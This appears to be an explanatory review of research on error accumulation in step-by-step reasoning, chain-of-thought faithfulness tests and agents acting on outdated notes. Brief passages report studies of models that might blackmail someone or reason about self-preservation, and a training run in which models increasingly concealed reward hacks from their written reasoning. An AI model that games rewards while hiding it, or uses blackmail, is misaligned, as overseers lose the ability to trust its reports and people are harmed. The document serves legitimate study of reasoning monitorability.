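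Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which reason at length before each answer, did not self-condition even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. They may have worked out each total from the original words, in which case the earlier errors would not have affected the result. Gemma 3 models using ordinary chain of thought still self-conditioned. Their prompts contained the earlier reasoning as well as the earlier answers.

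Thinking also let models handle many more words in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list that each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Words in one turn | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested failed beyond about six words. The error rates are calculated by applying pⁿ to the lengths, not measured at each step. A model can add numbers in any order and in groups, so it doesn't need to write 2,176 totals one after another.

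### Wrong updates and wrong states

Permutations remove that freedom. Rahmani used programs that reassign five variables 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 times, and counted an answer as correct only if all five final values were right. The program-tracing model failed on long programs mainly because it wrote the wrong next command. GPT-5 also got worse on longer programs, but it was told to output only the final values, so the comparison isn't between two models that both wrote their states in the answer.

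Permutations never repair an error, so the final values are normally a good check on the whole chain. The check is slightly weaker for the programs, because two variables can start with the same value. In one published example the values are 8, 4, 7, 8 and 7, so mistakenly swapping the two 8s would go unnoticed.

Updating the state incorrectly can be a bigger problem than fetching the wrong update. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, small transformers tracked permutations of binary variables in three written formats. Copying errors and incorrect state updates were the most common first mistakes. On longer tests, incorrect updates dominated in two formats, including the one with signposts to guide the lookup. The third format, which records changes in value, greatly reduced both kinds of error.

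Surrounding text can make a trivial update fail. In Serval's ledger task, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off had to add 1 to a counter at every step, and it made no mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while the sums of two integers were far less affected. In otherwise undisturbed runs, Serval added 10 to the written counter once, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs.

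### Frontier models in 2026

Results from late 2026 cover longer and less controlled tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line work into segments that each build on earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to 47% and 16%.

This illustrates compounding well but does not test independence. Each average is the geometric mean of six pass rates, each measured among the runs that reached that segment, so its sixth power must equal the share of runs that passed all six.

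In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which asks models to write code that simulates a 3D world, scores also fell as the number of stages grew. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they had on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The model's tools evidently affect how fast errors accumulate, so these curves don't measure a fixed error rate of the model alone.

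### Rechecking and voting

The model can correct a wrong row because the swaps are still in the prompt. It can go back to the last row that passed a check and apply the later swaps again. If checking catches and corrects a fraction c of the mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − c)(1 − p). Correcting 90% of mistakes raises the per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999, and the chance of 100 correct steps from 37% to 90%.

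Checking can also go wrong. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate it from the whole history if necessary. Gemma 3 models with chain of thought did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

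Removing old turns from the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, which contained fewer of its own errors. Removing old turns is safe for a running total, as it would be for the cups, because the model needs only the latest state. But it can't correct an error in that state. Zhang and colleagues' model likewise ignored false older states but failed when the latest one was false.

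When an agent changes files or websites, its errors can persist there as well as in its written record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that deleting a mistake from the record makes things worse if its effects remain in the environment.

Another approach is to compute each step several times and take a vote before moving on. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini handled each move, receiving only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system drew answers until one led every other by k votes. If all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, and samples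 are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-n}$$

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 99.9%, compared with 0.004% without voting. Voting takes about three samples per step, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of steps. With k = 3, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

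Voting works only if the samples fail on different steps. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same one. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding badly formatted and overly long answers, because the error rate rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens.

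Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority voting with Gemma 3 12B. At each turn, all their samples continued from the same long history, whereas each call in the Tower of Hanoi work started from only a short description of the current state. This may explain much of the difference in results, though the tasks and models also differed.

### Training on wrong states

Ordinary training examples contain only correct states, so a model gets no practice in continuing from a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chains whose latest state was false, and it became far more accurate after such states. However, the false states were artificial in both training and testing.

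In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training carries over to a model's own mistakes. They inserted errors into a fifth of the training solutions for four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, and followed each error with an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct step. The training didn't reward the model for producing the errors.

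| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. Where Qwen2.5 recognised most of these errors, it still corrected only 40%. In a quarter of its failed corrections, it wrote the same mistake again. The training raised final-answer scores on Sudoku by about ten points for two of the three models, and had little or no effect on final answers elsewhere.

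For each model, at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors in a sample also appeared among 10,000 artificial ones, so the inserted errors weren't unrealistic. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because a model makes a particular mistake in situations where it treats that mistake as correct, which is also where the model is least likely to detect it.

Training on a model's own failures avoids this mismatch. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut failed solutions to mathematics problems in half, let the model continue them, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 competition from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. Practice in recovery therefore accounts for at most 2.8 points of the gain.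 Some of the half-solutions may also not have contained a mistake yet.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a larger effect for agents that operate a computer. Training on recoveries raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 9.2% to 24.5%, a much bigger gain than from training on successful runs of the same workflows. Full recovery remained difficult when the agent took over long after the original error.

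Models can also be trained to correct errors in states that never appear as text. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) randomly corrupts a model's internal state during training, so the model has to find and correct the wrong values before continuing.

### Handing the updates to code

A program can find the next update for the model, apply it, or do both. Rahmani removed only the search by supplying the correct commands, and accuracy at 128 steps rose from near collapse to 90%.

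Serval's ledger shows the effect of supplying the state. The program put an exact reminder of the last valid count before every message. After the deliberate error of 10, this brought the counter back to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs. It also protected the counter from irrelevant text:

| Text added before each message | Runs with a counter error |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 |
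| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the exact count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, five never returned to the true count and four recovered but later went wrong again. The correct number appeared once, while the model's own wrong numbers filled the rest of the history. To correct a counter, the program only has to count messages, but knowing the true state of a long story would be much harder.

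If code both reads and applies the swaps, a few lines can follow a million of them without error. Sinha and colleagues point out that many real tasks are too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that a model can make mistakes when calling a tool. The model still has to translate swaps described in ordinary sentences into instructions. If it translates each one correctly with probability p, the chance of a perfect program is again pⁿ, and a mistranslated swap does as much damage as a miscalculated one. But most translations don't depend on the state, so a second pass can check each instruction against its sentence, in any order, without recalculating the chain.

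## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A wrong row can cause errors in later rows only if the model uses what it has written. Researchers test for this by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these tests were designed for exam-style questions, where it is hard to tell which steps should affect the answer, and they can overstate or understate how much the model relies on its written steps.

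Part of the difficulty is that a model may use its written steps even when it would have got the answer right without them. Similarly, someone who knows a phone number by heart may still read it off a card, and will misdial if the card has a misprint.

### Five ways to change the reasoning

| Test | Applied to the cups | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Keep the first three rows and ask where the ball is | The model needed the missing rows | It could finish without them |
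| Insert a mistake | Put in a wrong row and let the model continue | It worked from the wrong row | It ignored the row, or noticed the mistake |
| Replace the text with filler | Put dots in place of the rows | It needed what the rows said | It could track the cups silently |
| Rewrite one value | Move C in one row and work out what answer should follow | It used the value, if it gives the predicted answer | It got the value from somewhere else |
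| Resample a step | Have the model write one step again many times and compare the outcomes | The step affects the outcome | The alternatives all lead to the same place |

Cutting the text short tests whether the model needs the removed steps, not whether it uses the steps it writes. After the row for swap 5, only one swap is left, and most models can apply one swap without writing it down. Cutting the text there would rarely change the answer, even if the model had relied on every earlier row.

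Edits can also mislead if later states are left in place. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, false older states didn't affect the model's answer because a later, correct state was already in the text. The original versions of those older states had still helped to produce the later ones. To test whether a state affects the answer, the experimenter has to delete everything after the edit and let the model write it again. The edit must also be able to change the answer, so swapping A and B won't work if the question is about the ball under C.

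Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an answer can change even when nobody has edited the written steps. Any count of changed answers needs to be compared with the number that change in reruns without edits.

### The 2023 tests

Several of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, with an average length of four sentences. They then cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

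The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or edit.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
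| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The share of changed answers follows the model's accuracy without reasoning much more closely than the gain from reasoning, falling almost steadily down the table as accuracy without reasoning rises. LogiQA had the second-highest share, though reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the written reasoning where it has little ability to answer without it.

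That is plausible, but the accuracy scores alone explain some of the pattern. On ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time either way, so its answers with and without reasoning could differ on at most about 8% of questions. On AQuA, which has five options per question, it scored 28%, not far from the 20% expected from guessing, and guessed answers change easily.

The same study replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest sample. Accuracy did not rise on any task, so extra tokens alone could not explain the benefit of reasoning. Some newer models, however, do gain from filler. In the study, rewording the reasoning also made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry useful hidden information.

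*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later form of the filler test that replaces the whole text with a single "...", because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. This changes what the test measures, since a long row of dots removes only the content, while a single ellipsis also removes the extra positions the model could use for computing.

### Mistakes that the model notices

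An example from Lanham and colleagues shows how inserting a mistake could fail to reveal that a model uses its written steps. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population with at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6%. Since 6% wasn't an option, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was closer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had used the mistake.

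About a fifth of the inserted sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would also make the model look less dependent on its written steps than it was.

The bigger problem is that a model can read an error, reject it and continue correctly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore sorts the outcomes of its edits by whether the model bypasses the error, corrects it or carries it forward.

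| Place of the edit | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

The model corrected 44% of the early edits that it did not carry forward. A test that looked only at final answers would tend to count these as cases where the model did not use the text, although it had clearly read it.

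Late edits had less effect than early ones. In the constructions for tracking cups, late edits matter more because the answer depends on the latest row. The models may have largely settled on an answer by the later steps, or there may have been fewer steps left in which something could go wrong. According to the study's analysis, the difficulty of the task matters more than the place of the edit. With three or four steps left after a late edit, models carried the error forward 38.1% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, 25.9% on MMLU, and only 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

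*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an incorrect sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning, then checks whether the continued reasoning and the final answer are correct. Checking both is useful because it distinguishes a right answer that follows wrong reasoning from one that follows a visible correction.

One could also make the mistake harder to spot, as *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) does by having another model write a wrong next step in the style of the earlier ones. But that step still comes from outside the model being tested, which seems to matter a good deal. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits and sentences borrowed from other models barely changed how often it did either. Sentences resampled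 from the model itself had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior. The handwritten ones often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them.

A weak response to an inserted mistake may therefore mean only that the model rejected that particular sentence. Resampling avoids this problem, and it doesn't always show an effect. Sentences about self-preservation made little difference even when resampled. Resampling is less useful for tracking cups, though, because a competent model writes the same row almost every time, which would leave few alternatives to compare.

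### Rewriting a stored value

When a task has definite intermediate values, an experimenter can change one and calculate what the answer should become. Zhu and colleagues did this for products of two four-digit numbers, using the Qwen-2.5-1.5B model they had fine-tuned to write out its calculations. They changed one number in the written working, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. They counted an edit as successful only if the output matched a simulation of the same method with the altered number.

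In 8493 × 7, for example, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes the digit 1 and carries 2. Changing the carry to 4 made the next digit 7 instead of 5, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

| Outcome | Edits |
|---|---|
| Output matched the simulation | 7,383 |
| Model took a shortcut past the value | 1,291 |
| Model added the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| Partial product conflicted with its own digits | 496 |
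| Other errors, including copying | 62 |

The success rate was 74%, but a failure doesn't always mean the model ignored the text, because a model that uses the altered carry and then makes a mistake in the final addition also counts as failing. The clearest cases of ignored text are the shortcuts, which make up 13% of all edits and mostly involve multiplying by 0 or 1. When the problem included 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next written digit, but the model then gave the correct partial product, apparently by copying 7967.

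This is much better evidence than a changed answer alone that the model uses the written steps, because a disrupted model is unlikely to produce the exact number the simulation predicts. It also shows that the model's use of the steps can vary from line to line within a single calculation. Edits succeeded more often in the grid problems than in multiplication.

Zhu and colleagues also removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the multiplication traces and trained a model on the numbers and symbols alone. It did about as well as before. So for these problems, the model relies on the stored values, and the words mostly help the reader. This evidence is limited to one small model that had learned a fixed written procedure for two synthetic tasks. A general-purpose model has had no such training to compute each line from the one before.

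### Answers present before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's activations already contain its final answer before it starts to reason. They examined the activations at the last token before the reasoning, which in their prompts is the colon after "Let's think step by step". They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

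To build a simple probe, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They measured how well a new question's position along that direction predicted the answer. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

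They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. These figures are averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe AUC | Changed by ellipsis | Changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
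| Sports statements | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Ordering three objects | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The probe scored highest where reasoning helped least. It also detected the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a probe that detected only real anachronisms would have scored well below the 0.997 that this probe reached on those questions.

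The anachronism row clearly shows that models can use reasoning they hardly need. They did nearly as well with an ellipsis in place of their reasoning, yet when they were given wrong reasoning, they followed it two times in three. An answer that is already present before the reasoning can therefore still change.

In the last row, the probe often failed to read the answer in advance, but removing the reasoning still changed few answers. This is odd, particularly for Qwen 2.5 3B, whose accuracy was 83% with reasoning and 72% without. At least one in eight of its correct answers should have depended on the reasoning, but replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed none of the 50. Cox and colleagues point out that the ellipsis prompts kept the worked examples, while the prompts for answering without reasoning left them out. The examples probably made the task easier. The model may also have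 worked out the order of the objects after the colon, while reading the ellipsis and the words that introduce the answer. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but not that it had decided beforehand.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of equal size. The model sometimes invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. They acknowledge that they also added the direction at the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the model's choice directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

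The steering experiment was worth doing because a signal that can be read from a model's activations may not affect what the model does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted from activations whether a chain of reasoning was correct, with an AUC of 0.95, but could not use the signal to repair the errors. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found the same in a 3-million-parameter model trained on an arithmetic search task.

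With GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. Cox and colleagues suggest that such training makes the answer depend more on the written tokens. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they come from a single model.

### Serial work and dependence

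The amount of work the model has to do in sequence can reconcile these seemingly contradictory results. If a task needs more sequential steps than the model can carry out without writing, a correct answer must depend on the written steps, unless the model gets it by luck. If the model can do the task without writing, the written steps are optional. Dependence on the written steps should therefore increase with the amount of sequential work a task needs, relative to what the particular model can do without writing.

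Multiplication fits this well. Zhu and colleagues' model had difficulty multiplying even three-digit numbers without written working. When it multiplied four-digit numbers with written working, its output reflected most edits to that working. In about half of the cases where the output did not reflect an edit, the model had taken a shortcut, mostly when multiplying by 0 or 1, which needs almost no working. By contrast, recognizing that an iPhone at Iwo Jima is an anachronism takes one piece of knowledge and hardly any sequential steps.

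Lanham and colleagues also found that the effect of reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. On sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, reasoning changed the answer more often as the sums got harder, and less often as the models got larger. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying serial work directly. However, it varies difficulty in general and not just serial depth, because addition can be done in pairs, so 16 numbers take only four rounds, and longer sums also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

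The hypothesis explains much less about whether models use the steps they write. It can't explain why models followed wrong reasoning about anachronisms when they could have judged the anachronisms without written steps. The 4.8% figure for GSM8K doesn't refute it either, because the numbers in a school mathematics problem are still in the prompt and a model can redo a wrong sum, perhaps in writing.

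The cups task would allow a cleaner test, because one could vary only the number of swaps. In each trial, the experimenter would alter one complete row, delete everything after it, let the model continue, and compare its final row with the one that the altered row implies. With only two swaps, the model might well ignore the altered row and give the true answer, but a model that can't track several hundred swaps silently would have to use the altered row or start again from the list of swaps.

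### When training puts pressure on the text

Even a model that depends on its reasoning may not write down everything that affects its answer. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

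Training can thus make the text a worse record of what a model does without making the behavior rarer. The text's failure to mention a behavior is then poor evidence that it didn't occur. But a model that needs the row after swap 300 to compute the next row can't omit it as easily as it could omit any mention of a shortcut. It would have to store the same information in some other form, which would be harder for a reader to check.

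## Old notes and fresh reasoning when the state keeps changing

A model tracking the five cups has the whole list of swaps before it writes its first row. An agent, meaning a model that issues commands and reads the results, learns of changes while it works, so a note that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong two turns later. Mouseli and Moayedi built a small task around this problem to find out whether an agent's written reasoning helps because the agent keeps it or because the agent reasons afresh before each command.

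### Locks that toggle

The agent manages three log files and report.txt. Each file is in either /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It has eight turns, with one command per turn.

The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. An announcement gives the file's name but not its new state, so the agent has to know whether the file was locked before. It can check a lock with the stat command, but that uses a turn.

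Each lock works like the light switch in the parity problem. Its last known value and the number of toggles since then determine its current value. The counting is easy with only three toggles per episode, so a transformer's fixed depth probably doesn't explain mistakes on this task.

Mouseli and Moayedi independently varied whether the agent reasoned before each command or wrote the command alone, and how much of its earlier writing stayed in the prompt. The prompt kept either all of that writing, only the agent's short replies (which often contained a sentence or two of explanation), or only its commands. The file system's messages and the executed commands always stayed, so removing old notes never removed any evidence about the locks.

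They tested two open models, running Qwen3-8B for 500 episodes per condition and Qwen3.5-9B for 300. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that targeted a locked file.

| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
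| Yes | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In eight-turn episodes, generating reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it by another 0.5 points, which is consistent with no effect. Generating reasoning also helped Qwen3.5-9B more than keeping it did, by about 10.4 points compared with 1.4, but the difference is less clear. For that model, the effect of keeping reasoning could be up to 44% as large as the effect of generating it, compared with at most 7.6% for Qwen3-8B.

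In sixteen-turn episodes, which had seven toggles, keeping the old reasoning helped, lowering the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the short replies had no effect. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which feature of the longer episodes causes the difference.

### What the old notes were good for

Keeping the old reasoning had other benefits that the violation rate doesn't measure. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn when its old reasoning was kept and about 8,300 when it was removed, with similar violation rates, so the old notes seem to have reduced the amount of new reasoning it needed. Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task in 65% of episodes with its reasoning kept and 53% without, partly because it locked report.txt at the end more often.

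An agent's old notes mattered much more when it couldn't reason afresh before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi rebuilt 400 saved decisions per model with different amounts of earlier text and asked for a command without new reasoning. Restoring all the earlier text cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models reasoned first, neither had more than four violations, however much earlier text they kept.

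Some of that improvement is just caution. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files with old notes and no new reasoning, and 67 with new reasoning and no old notes.

An experiment can easily confuse the effect of keeping old reasoning with the effect of generating new reasoning. In a plain-text version of the task, without the usual chat format, Qwen3-8B mostly stopped reasoning when its old reasoning was deleted and the history contained only commands. In that condition, 87% of its turns had fewer than 20 characters of reasoning. Keeping the old reasoning cut violations from 17.7% to 7.6%, but at least some of that improvement may have come from the new reasoning the model then generated.

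### A correct note that goes out of date

To see what happens when a note becomes wrong, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 decision points per model at which the agent's latest note correctly described a log file as unlocked. They then compared a continuation in which nothing new happened to the file with one in which the next message announced a toggle, so the file was locked. The short replies stayed in the prompt in both cases.

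| Model | Reasoning before the command | Moved the file, no toggle | Moved the file after the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 of 75 | 17 of 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 of 75 | 1 of 75 |

Moving the file is correct before the toggle but breaks the rule after it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B behaved almost as if the announcement were absent. The outdated note increased the errors. The model moved the newly locked file 31 times with the note in its history, compared with 10 times when its history contained only commands.

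Another 75 cases per model reversed the setup, with a note that described the file as locked and a toggle that unlocked it. Here the toggle should make the agent more willing to move the file. With the toggle, Qwen3-8B's moves rose from 3 to 9 without reasoning and from 0 to 19 with reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B never moved the file without reasoning, but its moves rose from 0 to 8 with reasoning.

Across both kinds of case, current reasoning raised the net response to the toggle from 7% of cases to 33% for Qwen3-8B, and from 11% to 31% for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B often responded by checking the file, running stat on it in 36 of the 75 cases where the toggle had locked it. Reasoning gave a similar boost when the prompt contained no notes, so it makes the agent respond more to new events in general rather than specifically repairing old notes.

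Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file 21 times after reasoning. In all 21 cases, the file had been toggled before, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 of them, it wrote that the toggle had happened "again". It seems to have lost track of which toggles it had already counted.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested this explanation by labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", without adding any lock values. Unsafe moves fell from 26 with the original wording to 13 with the labels. The original wording had given 21 in the earlier run, and the count changed because long outputs vary between runs. The labels made no clear difference when the model didn't reason.

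Outdated information also causes errors in longer records. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios, with up to 150,000 tokens of context, in which later evidence invalidates something the model has stored about a user. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also struggled to recognise that one change should invalidate related memories.

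### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a perfect note

Reasoning before a command adds tokens, gives the model relevant text to read, and may also state the correct locks. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi placed different text before the command in 400 saved prompts per model. The table gives violations out of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
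| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Accurate table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

Neither the dots nor fluent reasoning about a different episode helped. Surprisingly, the agents often moved files that the accurate table listed as locked, even though the table was complete, up to date and right next to the command.

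The table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but it also made the agents act more and check less. Qwen3-8B used stat 18 times instead of 155, and its total violations rose from 21 to 32.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B without reasoning violated the rule 130 times. In 106 of those cases, the target was a log file whose last stated value was "locked", with no toggle since. To avoid these mistakes, the agent only had to apply the rule to a fact already in the prompt. Much of the 20.9-point benefit therefore probably comes from working out what the state permits rather than from tracking the state. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge both roles. The toggles may still have contributed indirectly, because no violations occurred before the first toggle.

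Evidence from old notes supports the same conclusion. Mouseli and Moayedi sorted the sentences in the agents' earlier replies by keywords, kept only some of them, and asked the agents for commands without new reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, sentences that gave only a lock value reduced violations from 39 to 24 in 400 decisions. Sentences that combined a lock value with an action word such as "move" or "check" reduced them to 8. The difference was smaller and less certain for Qwen3-8B.

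*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. In cases where an agent had ignored an observation and still held an outdated belief, correcting the belief by hand markedly raised the success rate. The two findings are compatible if those agents could still reason from the corrected belief, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi's agents had to issue a command immediately after reading the table.

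### Swapping the reasoning

The content of the reasoning evidently matters, but an agent might still override it when it conflicts with the history. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi made two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one log file started locked. The model reasoned about each copy separately. The researchers then swapped the reasoning between the copies and let the model issue its command for each.

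In the simplest pairs, nothing toggled the file's lock. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked copy, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, nearly as many as the 45 in which it moved the unlocked file. Qwen3.5-9B, also given reasoning written for the unlocked copy, moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, switching the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

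A harder set of pairs included one toggle of the file, so the agent had to reverse the starting value. The table shows the number of pairs in which it moved the file, out of 122 for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
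| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other copy | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models acted on the outdated starting value and moved the file more often when it was locked. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it more often when it was unlocked, but swapping the reasoning reversed the pattern again. Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning nearly eliminated unsafe moves after a toggle but didn't lead to more correct ones, and swapping the reasoning changed little.

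By the definition used for the cups, then, Qwen3-8B's reasoning as a whole is a used step. But when Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit lock statements in a finished piece of reasoning, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included the words "don't touch", and the agent did not move the file.

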